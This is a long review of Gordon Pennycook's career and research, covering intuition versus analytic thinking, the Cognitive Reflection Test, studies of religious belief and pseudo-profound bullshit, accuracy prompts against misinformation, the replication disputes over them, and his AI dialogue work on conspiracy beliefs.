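# Gordon Pennycook: His Career and Research, from Human Reasoning to Misinformation and AI Dialogue

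## Career, collaborators and honors

Gordon Pennycook is a Canadian cognitive psychologist at Cornell University. He studies when people stop to think rather than go with a first impression, and how that affects their beliefs. His profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes his field as "the science of human stupidity." He has examined this question in research on religion, the paranormal, moral judgment, health claims, fake news and conspiracy theories. Since 2024, he and his colleagues have also published experiments in which people discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI model. Participants come away believing the theory less, or more when the researchers instruct the model to argue for it.

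In the Cornell Chronicle's autumn 2024 podcast *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a ‘prebunking’ technique*, Pennycook said the interest behind his research began when he stopped believing in God in a small Saskatchewan town where, as far as he could tell, nobody else had.

### Two kinds of thinking, and a test

Psychologists of reasoning commonly divide thinking into two types. Type 1 processing, or intuition, is fast and produces an answer without deliberate effort. Type 2 processing, or analytic thinking, is slower and deliberate. People can use it to check or replace an intuitive answer, but also to find reasons for keeping it. If they mostly use it to defend what they already felt, more thinking will not bring them closer to the truth and may harden their views. Pennycook thinks that more thinking usually helps. He told Zena Ryder, in *Interview with Gordon Pennycook*, that more reflective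 people are better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suit their politics.

Pennycook and many others use the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to measure how readily someone stops to think. The test is a short set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. Shane Frederick, a decision researcher then at MIT and later at Yale, published it in 2005. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

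Ten cents comes to mind almost at once. But if the ball costs $0.10, the bat costs $1.10, and the pair comes to $1.20, which is ten cents too much. Call the price of the ball *b*. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, and the two prices have to add up to 1.10:

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10, and *b* = 0.05.

The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05.

Most adults can follow that algebra, and anyone can do the check that rules out ten cents. Researchers therefore take the answer "ten cents" as a sign that the person had an intuition and did not question it, and they use the number of correct answers across the whole set to measure the tendency to reflect. The inference is reasonable but can be wrong. Some people miss the problem because they are weak with numbers, and others get it right because they have seen it before. Solving a puzzle about sporting goods also differs from forming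 a belief about God or vaccines, and much of Pennycook's early research tries to find out whether the same habit of mind is involved in both.

### From Saskatchewan to Cornell

Pennycook received his BA from the University of Saskatchewan in 2009. According to the Canadian Society for Brain, Behaviour and Cognitive Science (CSBBCS), he worked there with Valerie Thompson, a psychologist of reasoning. He then moved to the University of Waterloo in Ontario, where he earned an MA in 2011 and a PhD in 2016 under Jonathan Fugelsang and Derek Koehler. His thesis, *What makes us think?*, was about what leads a person to reason analytically in one case and rely on intuition in another.

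Outside his thesis topic, Pennycook studied religious belief, moral values, creativity and science communication as a graduate student, according to the University of Waterloo's *Psych scholar whose research gained global attention graduates* (2016). More than 700 media outlets covered one of these studies, a paper he wrote with Nathaniel Barr, then a postdoctoral fellow, on people who rely on their smartphones instead of thinking for themselves.

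In 2016 he went to Yale on a Banting Postdoctoral Fellowship, a Canadian government award, to work with the psychologist David Rand. He planned to keep studying intuition and reflection, but the American presidential election led him to begin running experiments on why people share misinformation. "There was all this hullabaloo about fake news," he told Ryder. He changed his subject much more than his approach. He told the Cornell Chronicle that other researchers might begin with the structure of social media platforms, whereas he and his fellow cognitive psychologists begin with how the mind works. To him, why people accept a false headline and why they hold a religious belief are part of the same problem.

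The fellowship lasted two years. On July 1, 2018, Pennycook returned to Saskatchewan to join the University of Regina, where he taught behavioral science in the Hill and Levene Schools of Business and also held an appointment in psychology. That year he won a US$250,000 grant from the Miami Foundation as principal investigator, with Rand as co-investigator. The money came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, but the project was on fake news rather than AI. According to the University of Regina's *Fake news and social media*, the two planned to study why people fall for fake and hyperpartisan news, and to use the answers to develop interventions that social media companies could adopt. Pennycook's experiments with AI models came out six years later. While at Regina he also had grants from the Templeton Foundation and Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research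 Council, and he edited a book, *The New Reflectionism in Cognitive Psychology: Why Reason Matters*.

Pennycook moved to Cornell in 2023. As of December 2026, he is an associate professor in its Department of Psychology and the Dorothy and Ariz Mehta Faculty Leadership Fellow. He has kept an adjunct post in Regina's business schools. He publishes unusually often, with 33 journal articles by mid-2017, about 60 by 2020, and more than 140 by late 2026.

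### The people he works with

Pennycook wrote few of those papers alone, and the turns in his career follow his choice of colleagues fairly closely. Fugelsang and Koehler, both professors of psychology at Waterloo, trained him in the study of reasoning and decision-making and gave him a good deal of freedom. They "allowed and encouraged me to follow my interests," he said when he graduated. Koehler called him "a fast thinker, quick to make connections between ideas," and Fugelsang compared supervising him to having a senior postdoctoral researcher in the lab. Supervisors speak generously of a prizewinning student at graduation, but Fugelsang also credited Pennycook with widening the range of topics the group worked on, which agrees with Pennycook's own account.

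David Rand came to psychology from biology. He took a BA in computational biology at Cornell in 2004 and a PhD in systems biology at Harvard in 2009, and stayed at Harvard as a postdoctoral researcher in psychology until 2013. He then taught at Yale, where Pennycook joined him. According to *David Rand*, a profile from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he combines behavioral experiments, run online and in the field, with mathematical and computational models, and has long studied human cooperation. Like Pennycook, he frames decisions as a contest between intuition and deliberation, a view they shared before they worked on the same topic. Rand added methods suited to studying large numbers of people making quick choices on a screen.

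*Gordon Pennycook*, an entry in Neurotree's contributor-written online database of academic family trees, lists Shane Frederick, who invented the CRT, as a second postdoctoral mentor at Yale. CSBBCS, a better source, names only Rand.

By the summer of 2018, Rand had left Yale for MIT and Pennycook was leaving for Regina, but they kept working together. Rand is now a professor in the business school and in information science at Cornell, where Pennycook also works. They were previously both at Yale from 2016 to 2018.

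Thomas Costello joined them later. He worked on the trio's 2024 paper in *Science* as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT's Sloan School of Management. In that study, an AI model answered each person's stated reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, a procedure that later sections call a debunking dialogue. When the paper came out in September 2024, MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) described him as a professor of psychology at American University. He is now an assistant professor in the Department of Social and Decision Sciences at Carnegie Mellon University.

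Costello is the paper's first author and contributed part of the question behind it. Jason Bittel writes in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that Costello noticed most earlier research dealt with keeping people from believing conspiracy theories, and little with changing the minds of those who already did. He wanted to see how firm believers would respond to a mass of relevant facts. Hardly anyone knows enough to supply those facts for whatever theory a stranger holds, but a large language model can, since it is trained on books, research articles and official reports as well as the internet. Bittel, writing for Carnegie Mellon, names Costello, a faculty member there, as the developer of the chatbot, known publicly as DebunkBot, though the paper has three authors.

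Pennycook and Rand still publish together, now in larger teams. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can spread conspiracy theories as effectively as it debunks them. Pennycook and Rand are the last two of the nine authors.

### Honors

Pennycook became known outside psychology by winning an Ig Nobel Prize, a comic award for work that makes people "LAUGH, then THINK" (Improbable Research, *Announcing the 2016 Ig Nobel Prize winners*, 2016). The magazine *Annals of Improbable Research* presents the prizes at a ceremony at Harvard. On September 22, 2016, the Peace Prize went to Pennycook, Fugelsang, Koehler, Barr and Allan Cheyne, an emeritus professor at Waterloo, for studying how people receive pseudo-profound bullshit, meaning sentences that sound deep but were produced without regard for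 meaning or truth.

Weeks later, in October, Waterloo gave him its Alumni Gold Medal for his performance as a doctoral student. In June 2017 he received the Governor General's Gold Medal, a Canadian award for academic excellence. The citation, printed in the university's *Faculty of Arts takes to the Convocation stage today* (2017), describes his publication record as worthy of a tenured professor. It also records his ranking of first among 162 applicants for the Banting fellowship. It covers the implications of his work for economic decisions, altruism and religious belief, but does not mention fake news.

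In December 2017 the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute for journalism, named Pennycook and Rand its researchers of the year for their work on misinformation. They had tested whether the warnings that Facebook had begun attaching to stories disputed by fact-checkers work. According to Poynter (2017), they found that a warning makes people somewhat less likely to believe a false story, but it may make stories without warnings seem more credible, and it does little against a falsehood people have already seen. The network also thought that some of the press criticism of Facebook prompted by these findings "may have been misplaced."

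Pennycook received two Canadian honors in 2020. CSBBCS gave him its Vincent Di Lollo Early-Career Award, and Fugelsang, explaining the choice, cited his talent for devising experiments that challenge existing theory and his early work on who falls for fake news. Later that year, the Royal Society of Canada elected him to its College of New Scholars, Artists and Scientists, which recognizes early-career achievement. UQAM's *Gordon Pennycook*, a 2026 speaker's biography, also lists early-career awards, without dates, from the Association for Psychological Science, the Psychonomic Society and the International Social Cognition Network.

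Pennycook's most prestigious prize is the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which he, Costello and Rand were due to accept in February 2026 at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in Phoenix. The association, which publishes *Science*, has given the prize since 1923 and awards it to the journal's outstanding paper of the year, in this case the 2024 study of AI dialogues. In 2026 *Science* also issued an expression of concern about that paper, which means the journal is still evaluating problems with it but has not retracted it. Meagan Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, lists inconsistencies in how the researchers screened participants and errors in the public dataset.

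In June 2026, the Behavioral Science & Policy Association gave its Best Publication Award for Innovation in Behavioral Policy to a study of COVID-19 misinformation that Pennycook wrote with twelve coauthors. The study had nearly 35,000 participants in 16 countries. The award goes to research that brings behavioral science into policy and practice (MIT Sloan, 2026).

Pennycook's latest award is the Momentum Award from the Collaborative on the Science of Polarization and Misinformation (C-SPAM), an Ohio State University initiative. On December 3, 2026, FingerLakes1.com, a news site in upstate New York, reported in *Cornell psychologist Gordon Pennycook wins award for misinformation research* (2026) that the initiative had honored him for studying misinformation and developing ways to counter it with AI. C-SPAM gives one prize to researchers within six years of the PhD and the Momentum Award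 to those within twelve. Its *Early Career Achievement Awards* lists Pennycook, who was ten years past his PhD, as a recipient of the Momentum Award.

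## Analytic thinking: the Waterloo research

When Pennycook began graduate work, psychologists had described Type 1 (intuitive) and Type 2 (analytic) processing at length but disagreed about what makes a person switch from one to the other. Many theorists held that analytic thinking itself monitors intuitions and intervenes when one looks wrong. In *What makes us think?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) objected that this is circular, because analytic thinking would already have to be running to detect that it was needed, which leaves unexplained how it starts. They looked for the trigger in intuition instead. Pennycook's doctoral thesis sets out the same model.

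### The three-stage model

One of the problems the group used illustrates the model. In a study of 1,000 people, 995 are nurses and 5 are doctors. A researcher picks one of them, Paul, at random. Paul is 34, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, speaks well, follows politics and puts a lot of time into his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor?

Psychologists call the proportion of each group the base rate. Here the base rate suggests "nurse" and the description suggests "doctor." According to the model, both answers come to mind through Type 1 processing, because people can grasp a ratio as lopsided as 995 to 5 without calculating, but "doctor" comes to mind sooner and feels more natural.

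In the next stage, conflict detection, the person either notices that the two answers disagree or does not. Someone who does not notice says "doctor" after a cursory check, which is how psychologists have usually pictured bias.

If the person does notice the conflict, Type 2 processing begins in earnest and can take two forms. In rationalization, the person finds reasons to keep "doctor", such as doubting that many nurses live in that suburb, and never seriously weighs the numbers. In decoupling, the person suppresses "doctor" and settles on "nurse" or on a new answer that combines the two. Two people can therefore both say "doctor" for different reasons, because one didn't notice the conflict and the other noticed it but argued it away. Earlier theories of bias tended to focus on one of these failures, while the Waterloo model includes both.

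"Nurse" is almost certainly the better answer, though the description does count for something. Suppose it fits doctors *L* times as often as it fits nurses. Then

odds that Paul is a doctor = *L* × 5/995 = *L*/199.

"Doctor" is the more likely answer only if the description fits doctors more than 199 times as often as it fits non-doctors. A nice house and an interest in politics are hardly that much more common among doctors.

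### What response times show

Researchers cannot observe conflict detection directly, so they infer it from how long people take to answer. They compare the problem with a version in which the numbers match the description (995 doctors and 5 nurses). Someone who ignores the numbers should say "doctor" equally fast in both. Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic reported in 2008 that people say it more slowly when the numbers conflict with the description.

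Reading about Paul takes many seconds, which can hide a small delay, so Pennycook and his supervisors cut each description to one word. A student might see the word "kind," two groups such as nannies and politicians, and the number of people in each. In the first experiment, 62 Waterloo undergraduates worked through 132 of these items. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 60 others to extreme base rates (such as 995 to 5) or moderate ones (such as 700 to 300).

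| Average response time (milliseconds) | Numbers and stereotype agree | They conflict; student follows the stereotype | They conflict; student follows the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, extreme base rates | 696 | 1,095 | 1,258 |
| Experiment 2, extreme base rates | 787 | 1,385 | 1,504 |
| Experiment 2, moderate base rates | 778 | 898 | 1,470 |

The middle column of times is the evidence for conflict detection. In the first experiment, students who went with the stereotype against the numbers took about 400 milliseconds longer than when the two agreed, so the numbers slowed them down without changing their answer. Ten of the 58 students in this analysis (17.2%) showed no such delay, and they followed the numbers on only 5.8% of the conflict items, compared with 48.7% for the other students. The most biased students seem to have often missed the conflict.

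The authors credit the psychologist Jonathan Evans with a more mundane explanation for that pattern. Some students may habitually go by stereotypes and others by numbers, and each group may just be quicker to give its usual answer. The second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Moving from moderate to extreme base rates raised the delay on stereotyped answers from 120 to 598 milliseconds, but barely changed the delay on answers that followed the numbers (692 and 717). Because students were randomly assigned to the two base-rate groups, habits alone would not produce that difference.

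But the moderate condition is harder to interpret than the authors allow. With a 700-to-300 split, a trait needs to be only about 2.3 times as common in the smaller group for the stereotyped answer to be right. In the pretest, 18 students chose "kind" as typical of nannies and one chose it for politicians. Some of the quick answers that look like failures to detect a conflict may have been good judgments.

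In a third experiment, with 74 students, those who described themselves as more reflective and open-minded slowed down more before giving a stereotyped answer that conflicted with the numbers (*r* = .26). They were no slower when they overrode the stereotype. The correlation is modest, but it matters for Pennycook's later work because people who are more responsive to conflict may also be more inclined to question a belief.

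Response time is an indirect measure, however. In *Recognizing biased reasoning*, Janssen, Velinga and de Neys tried new tasks and found that people's confidence dropped when answers conflicted, but response times were a less reliable sign of the conflict. Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, whether intuition and analysis differ in kind or only in degree. De Neys doubts that data can settle it, and in *Analytic Engagement and the Perils of Reframing the Dual- and Single-Process Models* he rejected a proposal to rescue the debate by asking whether people engage in analysis all at once or by degrees.

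### Religion and the paranormal

Pennycook had started studying everyday beliefs before he finished the model. In *Analytic cognitive style predicts religious and paranormal belief*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2012) started from an old philosophical idea that understanding a claim involves accepting it, at least for a moment, and that doubting it takes a further step. If so, people who readily take that step should end up rejecting or revising more of what they hear. This would apply to religious claims even if they were not especially intuitive, as long as they were open to question.

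For the first study, the researchers recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 223 gave complete data. Participants took the three-item CRT and answered three problems like the one about Paul. Because a clever person might do well on these without being especially reflective, participants also took a ten-word vocabulary test and answered three base-rate problems whose descriptions fit neither group. Those base-rate problems measure whether someone can use the numbers when no stereotype interferes. Afterward, participants rated their belief in heaven, hell, miracles, an afterlife, angels and demons, and an immaterial soul, and said how often they prayed and attended services. A second study added paranormal beliefs such as extrasensory perception and levitation.

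More analytic participants believed less in both religious and paranormal claims, even after the authors adjusted for cognitive ability, education, age, sex, political ideology and religious participation. Many still believed in some form of God, but analytic thinkers were more likely to hold a less conventional idea of God, such as a creator who does not intervene in human affairs.

People who score higher on the CRT tend to be slightly less religious. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Pennycook, Ross, Koehler and Fugelsang pooled 31 studies with 15,078 participants and found a correlation of −.18 between CRT scores and religious belief. The square of this correlation is about 0.03, which means CRT scores account for roughly 3% of the variation in belief and are a poor predictor of whether a particular person is religious.

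Two other groups reported similar findings at about the same time. One consisted of Amitai Shenhav, Joshua Greene and Rand, who was not yet working with Pennycook. They thought that reflection weakens belief in God because that belief is unusually intuitive. Pennycook's group pointed out that, if so, reflection should be less strongly linked to belief in paranormal claims, which fewer people find intuitive. Later evidence gives this prediction little support. Mulukom (2023), in *Examining the relationship between metacognitive trust in thinking styles*, found that thinking style correlated more strongly with paranormal belief than with religious belief, although a fuller statistical model showed little difference between kinds of belief.

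### Smartphones and bullshit

With Nathaniel Barr, Pennycook extended the idea to smartphone use. Across three studies, people who gave more intuitive answers to reasoning problems also reported relying more on their smartphones to look things up. They did not spend more time on their phones for social media or entertainment, which suggests that they were looking things up to avoid mental effort. The studies were correlational, so they cannot show that phones make people think less.

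The research that won the Ig Nobel Prize tested how people react to meaningless sentences. For *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues took their material from two websites that randomly arrange buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." One of the sites draws its vocabulary from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a writer on alternative medicine and spirituality. In the first of four studies, 280 Waterloo undergraduates rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, so students on the whole found at least some depth in them.

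People who rated the bullshit statements more highly tended to have lower CRT scores, lower verbal ability and stronger religious and paranormal belief. Because some people might rate everything highly, the researchers also collected ratings of ordinary statements ("Newborn babies require constant attention") and sayings conventionally considered wise ("A wet person does not fear the rain"). These ratings were more weakly related, or unrelated, to thinking style and supernatural belief. The researchers also subtracted each person's ratings of the bullshit from their ratings of the sayings, and the difference was larger for more analytic people. General cynicism would not explain this result, because it would have lowered both ratings and left the difference unchanged.

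Pennycook and his colleagues suggested two reasons why a person might be fooled. Some people tend to accept whatever they read as true or meaningful, much as the 2012 paper had proposed. Others may fail at conflict detection and mistake vagueness for depth.

In a 2016 commentary, *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, Craig Dalton objected that a reader may find real meaning in a sentence regardless of what produced it. People find meaning in riddles, abstract poems and song lyrics, and he argued that a high rating may reflect a reader's own contemplation. Pennycook and his coauthors replied in *It's still bullshit* that the term describes how someone makes a statement, without concern for truth, and not how others take it. They agreed that some readers see profundity in the sentences. But if contemplation were producing the high ratings, they argued, reflective people should give more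 of them, and they presented further data against this prediction.

The definition answers Dalton's complaint about the word, but the data are the better reply because they bear on what the ratings measure. The data still describe averages, so an individual student who gave "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" a 4 may have had an interesting thought about it.

### From correlation to cause

None of these studies shows that analytic thinking changes what people believe. Losing their faith might instead lead people to value argument more, or a religious upbringing might both instill religious beliefs and discourage questioning. Adjusting for education and vocabulary does not rule out either possibility.

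For a few years, there seemed to be good experimental evidence that analytic thinking reduces religious belief. In *Analytic thinking promotes religious disbelief*, Gervais and Norenzayan (2012) reported four experiments in which subtle prompts to think analytically had this effect. In the best-known, 57 students looked at photographs of either Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower. Those who saw *The Thinker* reported weaker belief in God. In a 2015 review, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler relied partly on such research, citing experiments with "subtle manipulations," to argue that reflection has real consequences in everyday life.

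Two later attempts to replicate the statue experiment failed. Sanchez and colleagues repeated it in 2017 with 941 participants and found practically no difference between the groups. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues published an attempt to replicate 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They succeeded with 13, but not with the statue experiment.

These failures do not undermine the correlation, which has appeared in many samples, but they remove what had seemed the most direct evidence that reflection weakens religious belief. They do not rule out such an effect, because glancing at a sculpture may not make people more analytic. Under the three-stage model, a sculpture is also a poor prompt because it does not suggest an answer that conflicts with belief in God.

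### The later theory

Pennycook restated his position in *A framework for understanding reasoning errors* (Pennycook, 2022), a long chapter published online in December 2022 and in print the next year. In it, the stages have become intuition, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and reason. He concludes that people make many of their errors because they do not deliberate at all, and that deliberating usually makes them more accurate. In the preprint's abstract, he writes that deliberation reduces errors more than it adds to them, while in the published abstract he makes the stronger claim that it "rarely increases errors."

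He sets this against two rival views. Social intuitionists hold that reasoning is generally too weak to correct intuition. Supporters of identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning, think deliberation is powerful but that people use it to defend their own group's beliefs, so better reasoners can be more biased about politics. *Gordon Pennycook on unthinkingness conspiracies and what to do about them* (2025), an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, calls Pennycook's alternative "unthinkingness", an unwillingness to do mental work that most people could manage.

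The Waterloo experiments cannot show which of these views is right. The 2015 model includes rationalization, and students in the first experiment kept the stereotyped answer on more than half of the conflict items, often after a delay that the researchers attributed to rationalizing. Pennycook bases his claim that deliberation usually helps mainly on the wider research linking analytic thinking to skepticism about paranormal claims, conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and fake news. He is more careful about causation than he was in 2015, saying that experiments support a causal role for analytic thinking in some cases but not all.

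The theory predicts that good counterevidence should help people correct themselves, both by leading them to question an intuition and by giving them new information. It gives believers a competing answer that their intuition did not supply. If people mostly reason to protect their identities, the same evidence should lead them to look for a rebuttal. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) cite the chapter when interpreting their results in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, and argue that people are generally willing to update their beliefs when the evidence is compelling. They accept that psychological needs and motives may still play some part in why people believe conspiracy theories.

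## Misinformation: inattention, accuracy prompts and their critics

When Pennycook arrived at Yale in 2016, fabricated election stories were spreading on Facebook. Pennycook and Rand's *Lazy, not biased* cites an analysis in which the 20 most popular fake stories drew more likes, comments and shares than the 20 most popular real ones in the three months before the vote. Pennycook told the Cornell Chronicle in 2024 that it was still an open question whether such stories influenced the result. He studied the stories as part of his longstanding interest in why people believe what they do.

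### Lazy or biased

Many researchers attributed belief in political fake news to motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School argued that partisans use deliberation to defend their side, which is known as the identity-protective view. He had evidence from climate change and gun control, issues on which people with stronger analytic skills were more politically divided. If the same is true of fake news, a reflective Trump supporter should be more inclined than an unreflective one to believe a false story about Hillary Clinton. Pennycook and Rand instead expected reflection to help people recognize that the story was false.

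In January 2017 they showed 15 true and 15 false headlines, laid out as Facebook posts, to 802 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. A third of the headlines favored Democrats, a third favored Republicans ("Election Night: Hillary Was Drunk, Got Physical With Mook and Podesta"), and a third were not political. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale and later took a seven-item CRT. A second study that summer had 2,644 participants and 24 political headlines.

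The main measure was truth discernment, a person's average rating of true headlines minus their average rating of false ones. For example, a reader who rates true headlines 3.0 and false ones 1.8 on average would have a truth discernment of 1.2. If a lecture on fake news made her suspicious of everything and her averages fell to 2.6 and 1.4, she would believe fewer falsehoods, but her discernment would still be 1.2 because she would be no better at telling which headlines are true.

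The table shows how CRT scores correlated with people's judgments of headlines that suited their own politics.

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Clinton supporters | −.25 | .13 | .28 |
| Study 1, Trump supporters | −.08 | .16 | .20 |
| Study 2, Clinton supporters | −.20 | .08 | .23 |
| Study 2, Trump supporters | −.14 | .04 | .15 |

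Kahan's account predicts positive numbers in the first column. None are positive, although the −.08 could be due to chance. Pennycook and Rand then analyzed the 44 political headlines individually. More reflective people rated implausible headlines lower and plausible ones higher, regardless of how well the headlines suited their politics. The effect is modest, with CRT scores accounting for 5 to 7% of the variation in discernment across all participants and headlines.

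Participants were also more discerning about headlines that suited their side than about those that did not, but Pennycook and Rand went too far in concluding that they had no evidence of motivated reasoning. If the hypothetical reader adds 0.4 to her rating of every headline that flatters her party, true or false, she is biased even though her discernment stays at 1.2. The results are strong evidence against the idea that reflection makes partisans more gullible about fake news, but much weaker evidence against ordinary partisan bias. Fabricated stories are also an easy case for reflection, because many of them look absurd after a moment's thought. Flaws in arguments over climate policy or gun control are harder to spot, and Kahan may still be right about those arguments.

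Some later evidence suggests that reflection is only part of what protects people from misinformation. In PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, the researcher Biddlestone says that actively open-minded thinking mattered most in his team's experiments. The kind of reflective thinking that solves brainteasers did not reliably make people less susceptible on its own.

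Pennycook was cautious about how far the results would generalize, telling PsyPost (2018) that the study had not taken place on a real platform. In the same study, more reflective participants were less willing to share false headlines, but they were also less willing to share true ones. Among Trump supporters, CRT scores had essentially no relation to how well people separated true from false when deciding which political stories that favored their side to share.

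### Inattention

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) studied this gap between believing and sharing in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. They showed 36 headlines to 1,015 Americans and randomly assigned them either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it. People judging accuracy rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, and headlines that suited their politics 10.1 points more often than those that did not. People deciding what to share said they would consider sharing true headlines only 5.9 points more often than false ones, but headlines that suited their politics 19.3 points more often than those that did not. One false headline was about the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51.1%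 said they would consider sharing it.

Pennycook and his colleagues considered three explanations for why people share false news. People may mistakenly believe the story, or they may know it is false and share it anyway to help their side. Under the inattention account, which Pennycook favors, people care about truth but often do not consider it when they share, because social media directs their attention to pleasing followers or showing which group they belong to. Participants rated accuracy as more important to their sharing decisions than whether a story was funny, surprising, interesting or politically agreeable.

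A simplified version of the authors' model shows how preference and inattention differ:

value of sharing = *m*₁ × *w*₁ × accuracy + *m*₂ × *w*₂ × political fit

Each *w* is how much the person cares about that quality, and each *m* is 1 if the person has it in mind and 0 if not. If people share falsehoods because of their preferences, *w*₁ is small. If they do so because of inattention, *w*₁ is large but *m*₁ is often 0. A reminder about accuracy can change *m*₁ from 0 to 1 without changing *w*₁, so it should improve what people share a good deal under the inattention account and very little under the preference account.

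The researchers reminded people about accuracy by having them rate the accuracy of a single nonpolitical headline before they began, a method known as an accuracy prompt. In two experiments, with 727 and 780 participants, this lowered willingness to share false headlines by about 6% of the response scale and left willingness to share true ones unchanged. Sharing discernment, which is willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones, was 2.0 and 2.4 times as high as in the unprompted groups. Afterward, prompted and unprompted participants rated accuracy as equally important, which fits a change in attention better than a change in values. The prompt also worked in a more representative sample of 1,268 people, while rating how funny a headline was had no effect.

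Another experiment, with 710 participants, estimated how much each explanation contributes to the sharing of false headlines. One group rated the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. This reduced the sharing of false headlines by 51% (95% confidence interval 38% to 62%), and Pennycook and his colleagues attributed that reduction to inattention. They attributed 33% of the sharing to confusion, because people rated those headlines accurate, and 16% to preference, because people shared those headlines despite rating them inaccurate. The figure for inattention may be too high, because people who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, but would not feel that embarrassment when alone with their phones.

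The field test on Twitter avoided this problem because it measured real posts. The researchers sent private messages to 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy, and asked for an opinion on the accuracy of one nonpolitical headline. They randomized the date of each message to compare users who had just received one with users who had not yet received one. The news sources these users shared had averaged 0.34 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, on which Fox News scores 0.39 and *The New York Times* 0.93. The message raised that average by 0.007, or 2.1%, over the next 24 hours. The increase was 4.8% when the analysis excluded days on which a user would not have tweeted either way.

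The change was small, but it followed a single unsolicited message that many recipients may never have read. The researchers reran the analysis in 192 ways and found a significant improvement in 82% of them. As the inattention account predicts, the improvement came from retweets without comment, where people presumably think least, and not from posts they had written themselves.

### Sixteen countries

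*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023) extended the research well beyond the United States. The team showed each of 34,286 social media users 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19. Some participants judged the headlines' accuracy. Others said which they would share, with no preparation, after an accuracy prompt, or after reading four short tips on spotting false news.

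In every country, people with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, as were people who thought political opinions should rest more on evidence than on what their party says. The authors accept that motivation may matter alongside reasoning, so the contrast between the "lazy" and "biased" explanations is less sharp in this study than in the 2017 experiments.

The prompt raised sharing discernment by about 17% on average and the tips raised it by about 8%, although participants rated the tips as more helpful. The prompt's effect varied widely between countries. It was largest where people were much better at judging headlines than at choosing which to share, and the size of that gap correlated with the effect at .76. This supports the inattention account but also shows its limits. Participants in India believed false claims more than twice as much as those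 in the United Kingdom, and a reminder to think about accuracy cannot help people who have already considered whether a claim is accurate and misjudged it.

Andrew Guess, a misinformation researcher, told the journalist Chana Schoenberger that the paper "demonstrates conclusively in my mind" that the psychology of misinformation is similar around the world. However, the samples were not fully representative, and in some countries the participants were better educated than the general population.

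### The replication dispute

The main challenge to accuracy prompts concerns a smaller American study from the first months of the pandemic. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues reported that a prompt nearly tripled sharing discernment, and they recommended prompts as something "that social media platforms could directly implement."

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated the experiment in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, as part of a large replication program. They found no sign of an effect in the first 701 people (*p* = .67), so they recruited another 882, as they had planned to do if the first round failed. In the combined sample, the prompt had a small effect (*p* = .017, not corrected for analyzing the data twice). Sharing discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, compared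 with 2.8 times in the original experiment.

Most of the difference between the two studies lies in the unprompted groups. The gap between sharing true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations for prompted participants in both studies, but for unprompted participants it was 0.05 in the original and 0.10 in the replication. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that people may have become warier of COVID-19 falsehoods as the pandemic went on, which would leave less for a prompt to correct.

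They also pointed out that Pennycook's team had predicted the prompt would reduce the sharing of false headlines, but it had instead increased the sharing of true ones, and the published paper did not mention the prediction. The replication produced the predicted pattern. The effect also seemed to come mostly from the first few headlines after the prompt, though the evidence for this was weak. The effect was significant among Democrats and not among Republicans, but the difference between the parties was not significant, so this result cannot show that prompts fail with Republicans. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A ‘Nudge’ May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, Roozenbeek said these questions were especially relevant because some social media companies were considering prompts.

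Another team repeated the experiment in Kyrgyzstan, India and the United States. FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome of both attempts as "mixed."

In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) replied by pooling all 20 experiments on prompts that their group had run from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants, and applying the same analysis to each. Eleven of the experiments were unpublished, so selective publication could not explain the result.

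On a scale from 0 to 1, unprompted participants' willingness to share averaged 0.341 for false headlines and 0.396 for true ones. With a prompt, the averages were 0.309 and 0.404. Pennycook and Rand describe this as a 72% increase in sharing discernment and a 10% reduction in the sharing of false headlines. Both figures are correct, but the first is so large because unprompted participants were only slightly more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The 10% gives a better idea of what a platform might gain, and they call the effects "modest in size."

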